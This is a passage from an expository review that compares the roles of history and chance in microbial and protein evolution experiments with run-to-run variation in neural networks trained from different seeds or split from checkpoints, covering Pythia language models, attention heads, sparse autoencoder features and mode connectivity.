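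The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that twelve ancestors each found three populations, and that the experimenter measures the fitness of each population four times. An analysis of variance gives a mean square for each level, a measure of the variation at that level that also includes the variation from the levels below:

| Level | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
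| Among ancestors | 11 | 0.050 | σ²_e + 4σ²_c + 12σ²_h |
| Among replicates of one ancestor | 24 | 0.008 | σ²_e + 4σ²_c |
| Among measurements of one population | 108 | 0.002 | σ²_e |

The multiplier 4 is the number of measurements per population, and 12 is the number per ancestor. Subtracting each row from the one above leaves a single unknown:

σ²_c = (0.008 − 0.002) / 4 = 0.0015

σ²_h = (0.050 − 0.008) / 12 = 0.0035

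The three variances add up to 0.007, of which history accounts for 50 per cent, chance for 21 per cent and measurement error for 29 per cent. The variance of the twelve ancestors' averages is 0.050/12 ≈ 0.0042, but 0.0007 of this comes from chance and measurement error that three replicates and twelve measurements did not average out. Failing to subtract this 0.0007 would overstate the effect of history.

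Variances are in squared units, so researchers take their square roots before comparing history and chance with adaptation. If mean fitness rose by 0.20 in this example, adaptation would be 0.20, compared with 0.059 for history and 0.039 for chance.

### Why small experiments give imprecise answers

The number of ancestors limits the precision of the history estimate, and extra measurements cannot make up for having too few. Even if the effects were normally distributed and the mean square among replicates were known exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the history variance in the example would run from about 0.0014 to 0.0113. With the same mean squares from only four ancestors, it would run from about 0.0007 to 0.057.

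An estimated variance can be negative. If history had no effect, the first two mean squares in the table would have the same expected value, and the first would be smaller about half the time by luck, making the estimate negative. Researchers usually report such an estimate as zero. In a small experiment, an estimate of zero or a non-significant result is only weak evidence that history has no effect.

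### Final fitness and fitness gained

The apparent size of history's effect also depends on whether researchers analyse the final value of a trait or the change in it. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014), in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*, analysed the change in fitness. They let 432 lines of yeast diverge from a common ancestor for 250 generations, then chose 64 clones with a wide range of fitness. Each clone founded ten populations, which evolved for another 500 generations and gained 6.6 per cent in fitness on average. Differences between founders accounted for 50 per cent of the variance in these gains, chance for 29 per cent and measurement error for 21 per cent.

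Most of the 50 per cent reflects populations converging in fitness rather than a strong and lasting effect of history. Initial fitness alone accounted for 46 of the 50 percentage points, because less fit founders gained more. Suppose one founder starts at 0.95 and another at 1.05, and all their descendants reach 1.10. The founder then explains all the variation in fitness gained and none of the variation in final fitness.

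Once a founder's fitness was taken into account, its particular mutations explained only 4 per cent of the variance. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns, a form of epistasis in which a beneficial mutation helps less when the cell is already fit. To test this, they chose three genes whose loss seemed beneficial and deleted each one in 13 founders and several other strains. Each deletion helped less in fitter strains, and its benefit was close to zero in strains about 8 per cent fitter than the original ancestor.

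Diminishing returns need not have a single biological cause. Reddy and Desai (2021) show mathematically in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* that the pattern can arise when very many mutations change one another's effects. In a fit strain, most of these interactions are already favourable, so a new mutation that alters many of them is more likely to disrupt a good combination.

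*Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants* describes a larger yeast experiment, with 20 populations from each of 37 founders that each lacked one gene. Less fit founders again tended to adapt faster, but initial fitness predicted the gain less well, because some founders adapted consistently faster or slower than others with similar initial fitness.

The difference between final fitness and gain also matters for the heat-adapted *E. coli* lines. These had reached similar average fitness at 42.2 °C through mutations in either *rpoB* or *rho*. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023) moved five *rpoB* clones and five *rho* clones to 19 °C, near the lowest temperature the species tolerates. They started six populations from each clone and evolved them for 1,000 generations. By then,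 the *rho* populations were 6.4 per cent fitter at 19 °C than the ancestor of the heat experiment, while the *rpoB* populations were only 1.0 per cent fitter.

Relative to their own founders, however, the *rho* populations had gained 7 per cent in fitness and the *rpoB* populations 9 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Part of the final difference was therefore present at the start, when the *rho* clones were slightly fitter in the cold. The type of mutation explained 10 per cent of the variance in final fitness, and its effect remained significant after correcting for the founders' initial fitness (P = 0.029).

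Six of the 30 *rpoB* populations went extinct, but none of the 30 *rho* populations did. Four of the six came from a single clone. The fitness figures cover only the survivors, so they leave out the populations for which history may have mattered most.

### Resistance to a new drug

The same question matters in hospitals, because bacteria exposed to a new antibiotic have often evolved in the presence of another. Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, studied *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which causes many drug-resistant infections. In an earlier experiment, they had evolved six populations for 12 days in rising doses of ciprofloxacin. Three grew in biofilms, layers of cells attached to a surface, and three grew freely in liquid. A clone from each population then founded three new populations, which spent 12 days in rising doses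 of a second drug, ceftazidime.

They measured resistance by the minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest dose that stops the bacteria growing. After three days at half that dose, history accounted for 61.7 per cent of the total effect on ceftazidime resistance, adaptation for 30.7 per cent and chance for 7.6 per cent. By the end, at four times the original inhibitory dose, history's share had fallen to 31.4 per cent and adaptation's had risen to 47.8 per cent. The team concluded that strong selection reduces the effect of history but does not erase it.

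Santos-Lopez and colleagues calculated these percentages from a total that adds the change in the mean to the square roots of the variances for history and chance, so they are not shares of variance like those in the yeast experiment. In the illustrative example, with a rise of 0.20 in mean fitness, history would make up about 20 per cent of the total under their method instead of 50 per cent. History's share can also fall because the mean has risen, even if the populations are as different as before. Some real convergence did occur here, because the least resistant populations gained the most.

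The choice of doses may have preserved some of the differences. Each population received doses in proportion to its founder's initial resistance, so populations that began less resistant never had to survive the highest concentrations. A fixed schedule would have exposed all the populations to the same concentrations, but might have killed the least resistant ones.

History accounted for a much larger share of the effect on resistance to ciprofloxacin, a drug that was absent from the second phase. In a repeat of the experiment with the drug imipenem, history accounted for 75 per cent of the total effect on ciprofloxacin resistance, against 33.2 per cent for imipenem resistance. As with cell size on maltose, history had more influence on a trait that was not under direct selection. The populations from biofilms often lost their ciprofloxacin resistance, mainly because the original mutations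 reverted.

Bacteria that have never been exposed to a drug can also differ in how easily they evolve resistance to it. In *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, Card, LaBar and colleagues (2019) exposed the LTEE ancestor and one clone from each of four populations at generation 50,000 to four antibiotics. The evolved clones were usually more susceptible than the ancestor. If diminishing returns applied to resistance, they should have gained more resistance than the ancestor did and caught up.

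In general they did not. The gains differed significantly among strains for ceftriaxone (P = 0.0001) and tetracycline (P = 0.038), but the differences did not depend on how susceptible the strains were at first. The tetracycline result would be weak alone, since it was one of four tests. Card and colleagues therefore tested earlier clones from the population that had shown the clearest limit. All the clones from generation 2,000 onwards evolved less resistance than the ancestor, as did one of two clones from generation 1,500. Nearly all these clones started out exactly as susceptible as the ancestor, so measuring their initial resistance would not have shown that they would evolve less of it.

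The second phase of this experiment was a single round of selection, so it shows how much resistance a strain can gain in one step. The weaker strains might still catch up over a longer period.

### Similar traits, different genes

Populations can converge in a trait while keeping different mutations. In *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013) took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to different host plants or to alternating hosts, and passed each lineage through tobacco plants 15 times. The lineages' earlier adaptation to particular hosts largely disappeared, but 68 of the 94 mutations from the first phase remained.

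Retained mutations show that the lineages had different pasts, but not that those pasts influenced later evolution, since a neutral mutation can persist simply because nothing removes it. A more informative test is whether populations with different histories acquire different new mutations, and the experiments disagree on this.

In the yeast experiment, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues sequenced 105 clones descended from 13 founders and found that two clones from the same founder were no more likely to share mutated genes than two clones from different founders. In *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016) evolved 16 populations of *E. coli* for 1,000 generations, each on one of four nutrients, then moved them all to a new environment for another 1,000. The populations' final fitness depended on their first nutrient.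 Differences in fitness at the start of the second phase cannot fully explain this, because populations from acetate became fitter than some others that had started at a similar level. As in yeast, the study found no link between a population's history and which genes mutated in the second phase, but with only 31 new mutations among 16 clones, it could have detected only a strong link.

The heat-adapted bacteria, in contrast, acquired mutations in different sets of genes in the cold, depending on their history. This may be because they had diverged further than the yeast. They had accumulated about 11 mutations each, often in genes that affect the activity of many others, whereas the 13 yeast founders had about four each.

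In *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021), Karkare, Lai and colleagues show how populations can take different genetic routes to the same fitness. They examined 24 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved for 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. Mutations that disable the gene *lacI* occur often and help the ancestor start growing on lactose sooner, but they reached a detectable frequency in only 16 populations. When the team introduced such a mutation into clones from the other eight, it lowered fitness by 7 per cent on average. Those eight populations had evolved another way to start growing quickly, and they were as fit as the rest.

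### Ancestral proteins

Xie and colleagues measured the effects of chance and history over much longer spans of time. They studied proteins of the BCL-2 family, which help control cell death in animals. Some bind strongly to two other proteins, BID and NOXA, and others bind only to BID. The team inferred the sequences of ancestral proteins up to about a billion years old by comparing sequences from living animals, then made genes for the ancestral proteins.

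The researchers inserted each gene into a virus that could produce many infectious offspring only if the protein met the binding requirement. Three proteins, including one from present-day humans, had to lose their ability to bind NOXA, and three others, including another human protein, had to gain it. Each of the six proteins was used to start four populations, which evolved for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

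All 24 populations evolved the required binding, but through very different changes. Of the 100 new amino acids that reached a frequency above 5 per cent in at least one population, 73 did so in only one. Two populations that started from the same protein differed in 78 per cent of their changes on average, compared with 92 per cent for populations that started from different proteins under the same selection.

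Xie and colleagues compared the effects of chance and history using genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of the gene differ at a given site. They calculated it within single populations (V_r), among populations from one starting protein (V_g), and among populations from different starting proteins (V_t). On average, V_g was 30 per cent greater than V_r, and V_t was 80 per cent greater than V_g. The first increase measures the effect of chance and the second the effect of history. If V_r were 0.10, for example, V_g would be 0.13 and V_t about 0.23. These effects multiply, whereas the variances in the nested model add, so the 80 per cent cannot be compared with the 50 per cent in the yeast experiment.

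Epistasis explains the effect of history. The team took the mutations that had changed a protein's binding and put them into other starting proteins that had undergone the same selection. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations did not produce the required binding. The one successful transfer was between the two most similar proteins.

History sometimes affected whether the function evolved. In a further test, viruses needed a protein that bound NOXA but not BID, a combination the team had not found in the family's history. Viruses carrying human MCL-1, which binds both, readily evolved such a protein. Two evolved variants of human BCL-2 had also acquired the ability to bind both, but viruses carrying them went extinct under this selection.

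### How far apart the ancestors are

The effect of history in the protein experiment grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. Between the most distantly related human proteins, history would roughly double the genetic variance, an effect about three times as large as the estimated effect of chance. History had a larger effect than chance even over the shortest distances in the study, but the difference was smaller.

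Smith and colleagues compared short and long histories within one experiment. They began with four natural strains of *E. coli*, two of which shared only 57 per cent of their combined genes. They also made three variants of each strain, each with one mutation that had been beneficial in an earlier evolution experiment. Each of the 16 resulting strains founded three populations in each of four environments, and all 192 populations evolved for 2,000 generations.

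The natural strains still differed greatly at the end, and in two environments these differences contributed more to final fitness than adaptation did. Part of this effect remained from the start, because the strains' initial fitness differed by more than most populations gained. When the team analysed the change in fitness instead, the strain still had an effect in three of the four environments, while the effect of chance was generally small.

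Among variants of the same natural strain, fitter ones gained less in 15 of 16 comparisons, a pattern known as diminishing returns. The pattern did not hold in general across all 16 strains, so a rule learned from closely related strains did not predict how distant ones would adapt.

Comparisons of species in nature also suggest that lineages converge less the more they have already diverged. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both dig insect larvae out of wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. Blount and colleagues consider the experimental support for this pattern only tentative. Most laboratory studies start from very similar strains, so they may underestimate how much history matters for distantly related lineages.

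### One gene can be enough

Distance is only a rough guide, because a single mutation can also change what a population is able to evolve. Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* by deleting the gene *fimA* from a strain of *E. coli*. The gene encodes the main component of hair-like structures that the bacterium uses to stick to surfaces and form biofilms. The team evolved 12 populations with the gene and 12 without it for 91 days, or about 215 generations. Half of each group grew in well-mixed flasks and half in tubes, where there is more oxygen near the surface.

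In the tubes, populations with *fimA* soon formed more biofilm, which let them live at the surface as well as in the liquid. Tube populations without the gene reached a mean fitness of 1.04 relative to their own ancestor, compared with 1.29 to 1.40 in the other three groups. In the flasks, which had no separate surface habitat, losing the gene did not limit adaptation in this way.

Diminishing returns could also have produced the low figure, because the strain without *fimA* was fitter at the start, having saved the energy that the other strain used to make the structures. Patton and colleagues therefore compared the evolved populations with a common reference, the ancestor without *fimA*. The populations that had kept the gene overtook this ancestor, though only narrowly in the tubes (P = 0.047), and improved more on this scale than those that had lost the gene. The deletion thus gave an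 early advantage but limited later gains.

*Tell Me Where You've Been and I'll Tell You How You'll Evolve*, a commentary on such studies, describes a virus experiment with a similar result. Two populations adapted under different conditions to compensate for the same harmful mutation, and were then moved to a common environment. Only one gained fitness there. The commentary suggests that history matters more when past and present selection act on the same genes or on interacting genes. If they act on unrelated processes, even strong past selection may have little effect.

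Patton and colleagues describe the loss of *fimA* as an evolutionary dead end. That claim may be too strong after only 215 generations. *E. coli* has other genes for structures that help cells stick together. Most of these genes are inactive in this strain under normal laboratory conditions. None of the populations without *fimA* regained the ability to form biofilms during the experiment, but a mutation that activated one of these genes might still restore it.

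## Networks trained from many random seeds

In a multi-seed study, researchers train a network several times with the same architecture, training data and settings but different seeds. Any differences between the finished networks therefore come from the random choices. This is a parallel replay experiment, except that the runs usually start from different initial weights. As a result, most multi-seed studies cannot show whether two runs differ because of their starting points or because of something that happened during training.

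### Fifty language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The original release had one run for each model size. To measure the effect of the seed, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to ten per size and 50 in all. The new runs come with about 7,000 checkpoints.

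Every run took 143,000 training steps on the same collection of English text, with the same settings. The seed controlled both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training program shuffled the documents before joining them into sequences of equal length, so the runs differed in both the sequences and their order.

Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy on a set of eight tests, but they agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa:

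κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two runs choose the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If each question has four options and each model picks them about equally often, c is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to 37.5 per cent of the questions. The early peak may occur because all the models at first choose the same wrong answers. The later pattern resembles the one in the heat-adapted bacteria, which all became much fitter although pairs of lines shared on average only about a fifth of their mutated genes.

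The team also sorted the checkpoints of each run into five states, using summary statistics of the weights such as their size and spread. In 48 runs, training passed through the states in order. The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Their loss rose suddenly during training, and they were the only runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Averaging all ten runs of that model would mix two kinds of run, just as averaging LTEE populations with normal and high mutation rates would.

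The weights of the two failed runs began to change in an unusual way long before accuracy dropped. This suggests that researchers could stop a failing run early, but predictions from an incomplete run became reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. For complete runs of the largest model, the states predicted final accuracy almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). There were only ten runs, so the two failures probably account for most of that fit. At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, R² was 0.03.

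Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3 to 56 per cent. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have occurred at the largest size about 4 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that larger models fail more often.

### Predictions that improve and diverge

Accuracy depends only on which answer a model prefers, and a model also assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities between Pythia runs using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

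KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two runs assign to token s, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text set aside from training. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and found four phases:

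| Phase | Training steps | Predictions | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Almost constant |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Each token's overall frequency, regardless of context | Falls sharply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Context begins to matter | Rises sharply |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 to the end | Use of context improves | Falls slowly in the larger models |

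The models' loss fell throughout, even in the third phase. Two models can both become more accurate while growing less alike. Suppose three tokens could come next, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If two models each give every token a probability of one third, the divergence between them is 0, and the divergence of each from the truth is 0.46 (using natural logarithms). If training then moves one model to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 and the other to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, the divergence of each from the truth falls to 0.08, but the divergence between them rises to 0.32.

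Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Divergence among the smallest models levelled off after the third phase and ended about where it had started. That starting divergence was already fairly low, because untrained models all give nearly equal probabilities to every token, so the smallest models had still learned much in common.

Agreement between runs also varied greatly by kind of word, which the averages don't show. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They agreed less on rare tokens than they had before training.

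The fourth phase starts at about the time induction heads form. An attention head determines how much the network draws on each earlier token. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training. However, the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, also stops rising at about step 2,000, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that its early rise may have affected their results. Training the same models on a different learning-rate schedule would help to separate the two explanations.

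Their sample also includes seed 3 of the largest model, which is one of the two failed runs. That run is in four of the ten pairs at that size, so the other large models may agree with each other more closely than the average suggests.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks that score alike on familiar inputs can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned one pre-trained language model, BERT, 100 times. The resulting models scored alike on the standard test but very differently on a test of syntax. The LTEE populations likewise had nearly equal fitness on glucose but not on maltose. In both cases, training or selection acted on performance in one setting and left performance in others freer to vary.

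Later work found that such differences can fall into distinct groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English speakers turn "The dog that has eaten is happy" into a question by moving "is", the verb of the main clause, to the front. A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary verb and produce "Has the dog that eaten is happy?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used sentences for which the rules give different results.

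Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks in each condition. With three layers, the networks' scores clustered around 70 per cent, so most applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so they tended to follow one rule consistently, but which rule depended on the seed. Adding training sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule made more networks learn it, but even when all such sentences favoured it, some networks still learned the other.

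The mean score would describe almost none of the larger networks. The heat-adapted bacteria had the same problem, since the average overlap between pairs of lines hid two routes of adaptation. In this task, unlike in the comparison of Pythia models, greater size made some networks less alike.

### Abilities that appear in some runs

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, and researchers disagree about why. They usually train only one network of each size when they study the question. Zhao and colleagues propose that a single network tends either to acquire such an ability or not, but that the probability of acquiring it rises gradually with size.

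In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. None of the smallest networks succeeded. The results split abruptly into successes and failures once networks had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. As networks grew beyond that threshold, the share with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose gradually, as did their average accuracy. The most common result jumped from failure to success only at a larger size.

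An example shows how a gradual change can look sudden. Suppose a successful network scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0, and the share of successes at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The mean score then rises steadily from 18 to 72 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90 per cent between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trained one network per size might see the jump between any two consecutive sizes, or might not see it at all. In about 39 per cent of such experiments, at least one network would score lower than the next smaller one.

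The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They added this score because sceptics argue that sudden jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer in pre-trained Qwen2.5 models with random values. They then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 10 per cent of the data were questions, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0 and others scored at least 25 per cent. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25 per cent or higher. The split among the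 smaller models did not appear in the training loss.

The Qwen result is narrow. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so the models differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. The 80 models also shared most of their pre-trained weights, which makes them more like populations founded from one ancestor than 80 independent runs. The addition experiment is better evidence about training from scratch. Its share of successful seeds corresponds to the share of restarts that became Cit+, measured from the start of a run.

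### When attention heads appear, and where

Networks that behave alike may still differ inside. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond. The parts may perform the same function, develop at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other parts in the same way, or have similar geometry in their weights or activity.

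Trott applied this scheme to attention heads that focus on the immediately preceding token, using Pythia models of four sizes with nine seeds per size. These heads appeared around step 1,000 in all the models, slightly earlier in larger ones. Their positions varied more than their timing; in the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

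The growth of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the rise is more informative than the high correlations.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same regular timing and variable position in how models interpret ambiguous words. The word "lamb", for instance, means something different after "marinated" than after "friendly". In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, attention to the clarifying word grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most attention to that word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

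The two studies used the same nine networks, so they are not independent. They may also have detected the same heads. In the original Pythia model, the head with the strongest response to the clarifying word attended mainly to whatever token came just before the ambiguous one. Rivière and Trott also disabled two heads in that model, which made it worse at distinguishing meanings. They did not repeat this test in the other seeds, so the only evidence that the corresponding heads do the same job there is what those heads attend to.

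Rivière and Trott compare the result to biological neural circuits, which can produce almost indistinguishable activity from different components. The result also resembles the LTEE, where the same genes mutated repeatedly but rarely in the same way. But networks are not always less repeatable in mechanism than in behaviour. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every Pythia run, whereas the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to form questions could follow opposite rules.

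In a larger study, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads across up to 50 retrainings of the same design. They gave every network the same prompts and recorded how much each head attended to each token. For each head, they then found the most similar head in the same layer of every other network, using cosine similarity, which for attention patterns runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Across designs, heads in the middle layers generally varied most.

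Any two heads agree on the first token, which can attend only to itself, so a similarity of 0.70 does not mean that two heads are 70 per cent alike. A head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token have a similarity of 0.2 on a prompt of five tokens and 0.02 on a prompt of 50. This may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found lower similarity on longer prompts. Choosing the best match among several heads raises the figure further. Heads from untrained networks would provide a null model, as randomly placed mutations do for overlap between genes.

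These baseline effects matter less when a study compares two training methods on the same prompts and design. Bali and colleagues found that adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, made the heads of deeper networks considerably more alike across seeds while barely changing the quality of the networks' predictions. The repeatability of a mechanism depends partly on the set-up, just as the starved bacteria's evolution was less repeatable in a smaller volume of medium.

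### Matching neurons and features

Biologists can ask whether *pykF* mutated in all twelve LTEE populations because every population inherited that gene from the same ancestor. Neurons in networks with different initial weights have no such shared identity. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the seventh neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventh neuron in another.

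Networks can also represent the same information in different combinations of neurons. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes an experiment with image classifiers trained from three seeds. In each classifier, the last layer before the output represents an image as a list of numbers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, numbers at the same place in the list had an average correlation of 0.005 between seeds. After a rotation that aligned the networks as closely as possible, the correlation was 0.902. Because the rotation mixes all the numbers, this result shows that the layers contain similar information, but not that individual neurons correspond.

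Matching neurons one to one can fail even when two networks represent the same things. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate that if a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best counterpart responds equally to that feature and two others, their correlation is only 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. They also trained pairs of small networks on data with 64 features. Both networks in a pair represented many of the same features, but most neurons had no counterpart with a similarity above 0.5.

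Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In Longon and colleagues' experiment, networks with 16 or 32 neurons matched much better when compared by these features instead of by neurons, but networks with 8 neurons did not. A sparse autoencoder also has a random seed, so its features can differ between training runs on the same network.

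The size of this effect varies widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders trained from different seeds shared 30 per cent of their features for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others, and the features that rarely reappeared contributed little to the model's predictions. The training method also affects how many features match. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that 46.5 per cent of features matched for GPT-2 with one common method and 75.3 per cent with another.

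In the nested model for two-phase experiments, variation between autoencoders trained on the same network would count as measurement error. A study would need to train several autoencoders on each network to separate this error from real differences between networks.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared features across nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 per cent of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average similarity was above 0.9. But an autoencoder trained on one network usually reconstructed another network's activity worse than a constant guess. After a rotation to align the two networks, it captured 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. McCann concludes that the networks compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

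Good reconstruction is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it can occur without any shared features. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, an autoencoder captured 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. It is also hard to explain why the features were so similar before rotation. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among some 4,000 features should have a similarity below 0.2. The features may have matched because the autoencoders all started from the same random weights and kept traces of them, but this is only a guess.

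McCann's more demanding test checked whether a feature responds to the same tokens in both networks. Without the rotation, at most about 8 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5 between networks. With it, 15 to 51 per cent did, depending on the layer. The test used a single autoencoder for both networks, so differences between autoencoder seeds cannot explain the many features that failed to match. Either the networks really differ in those features, or a rotation is too simple to align them.

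## Networks restarted from checkpoints or given different histories

A researcher can find out when networks diverge by copying one network partway through training and giving the copies different random choices from then on. Any difference between the finished copies must have arisen after the split. Comparing only finished networks cannot show when they diverged.

### Splitting a run in two

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They repeated this for many values of k.

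They then asked whether the two finished copies lay in the same region of low error. The weights of a network define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the error at each point gives this space a landscape, in which training tends to move downhill. The error barrier is the highest error on the straight line between two networks, minus the average of their own errors:

B = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

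Here W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two networks, E is the share of images a network misclassifies, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the two networks misclassify 8 and 9 per cent of images, and the worst network on the line between them misclassifies 30 per cent, the barrier is 21.5 percentage points. A loss barrier is the same quantity calculated from the loss. Frankle and colleagues tested 30 points on each line and treated anything below 2 percentage points as no barrier. They called a network stable at step k if copies made at that step ended with no barrier between them.

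Only the smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, was stable from the start. When the other networks split at step 0, the error between the finished copies rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started with identical weights. All of these networks became stable fairly early in training:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
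| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The figures are for error on test images. Measured by error on the ImageNet training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any step tested.

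Copies made later also have less time to diverge, which could produce the same pattern. The replays of evolving programs had a similar problem, because every restart ended at generation 200. Frankle and colleagues checked this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, regardless of when they were split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the state of the network at the split was responsible. Timing also matters for pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that the sparsest networks found by one standard pruning method reach full accuracy only if the full network was already stable.

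Copies in the same region can still make different predictions. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the splitting experiment and also measured the share of test images that two copies labelled differently. They calculated the distance between the copies by dividing this share by the share expected if their errors were independent. For two networks that each misclassify 10 per cent of images in ten classes, the expected share is about 19 per cent, so disagreement on 9.4 per cent of images would give a distance of about 0.5.

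In ResNet-20, the barrier between copies disappeared within two to three epochs. Copies that split after that still differed in their predictions, but they differed less the later they split. Fort and colleagues trained for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, so neither a falling learning rate nor a lack of time explains the trend. Early training therefore determines which region a network will reach, but later chance events still affect its predictions for individual images.

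### Changing a single weight

In these experiments, the copies receive different random choices at every step after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this source of variation and made one small change instead:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make two copies and add a small change to the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, in the same order, and the same alterations to the images.
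4. Measure how far apart the finished networks are.

These two designs match the two experiments that Beatty found in Gould's book. Frankle and colleagues restarted from an identical point and let later chance events differ. Kwok and colleagues changed one event and kept all later chance events the same. Biologists cannot run this second kind of experiment because they cannot make the same mutations occur in the same cells again.

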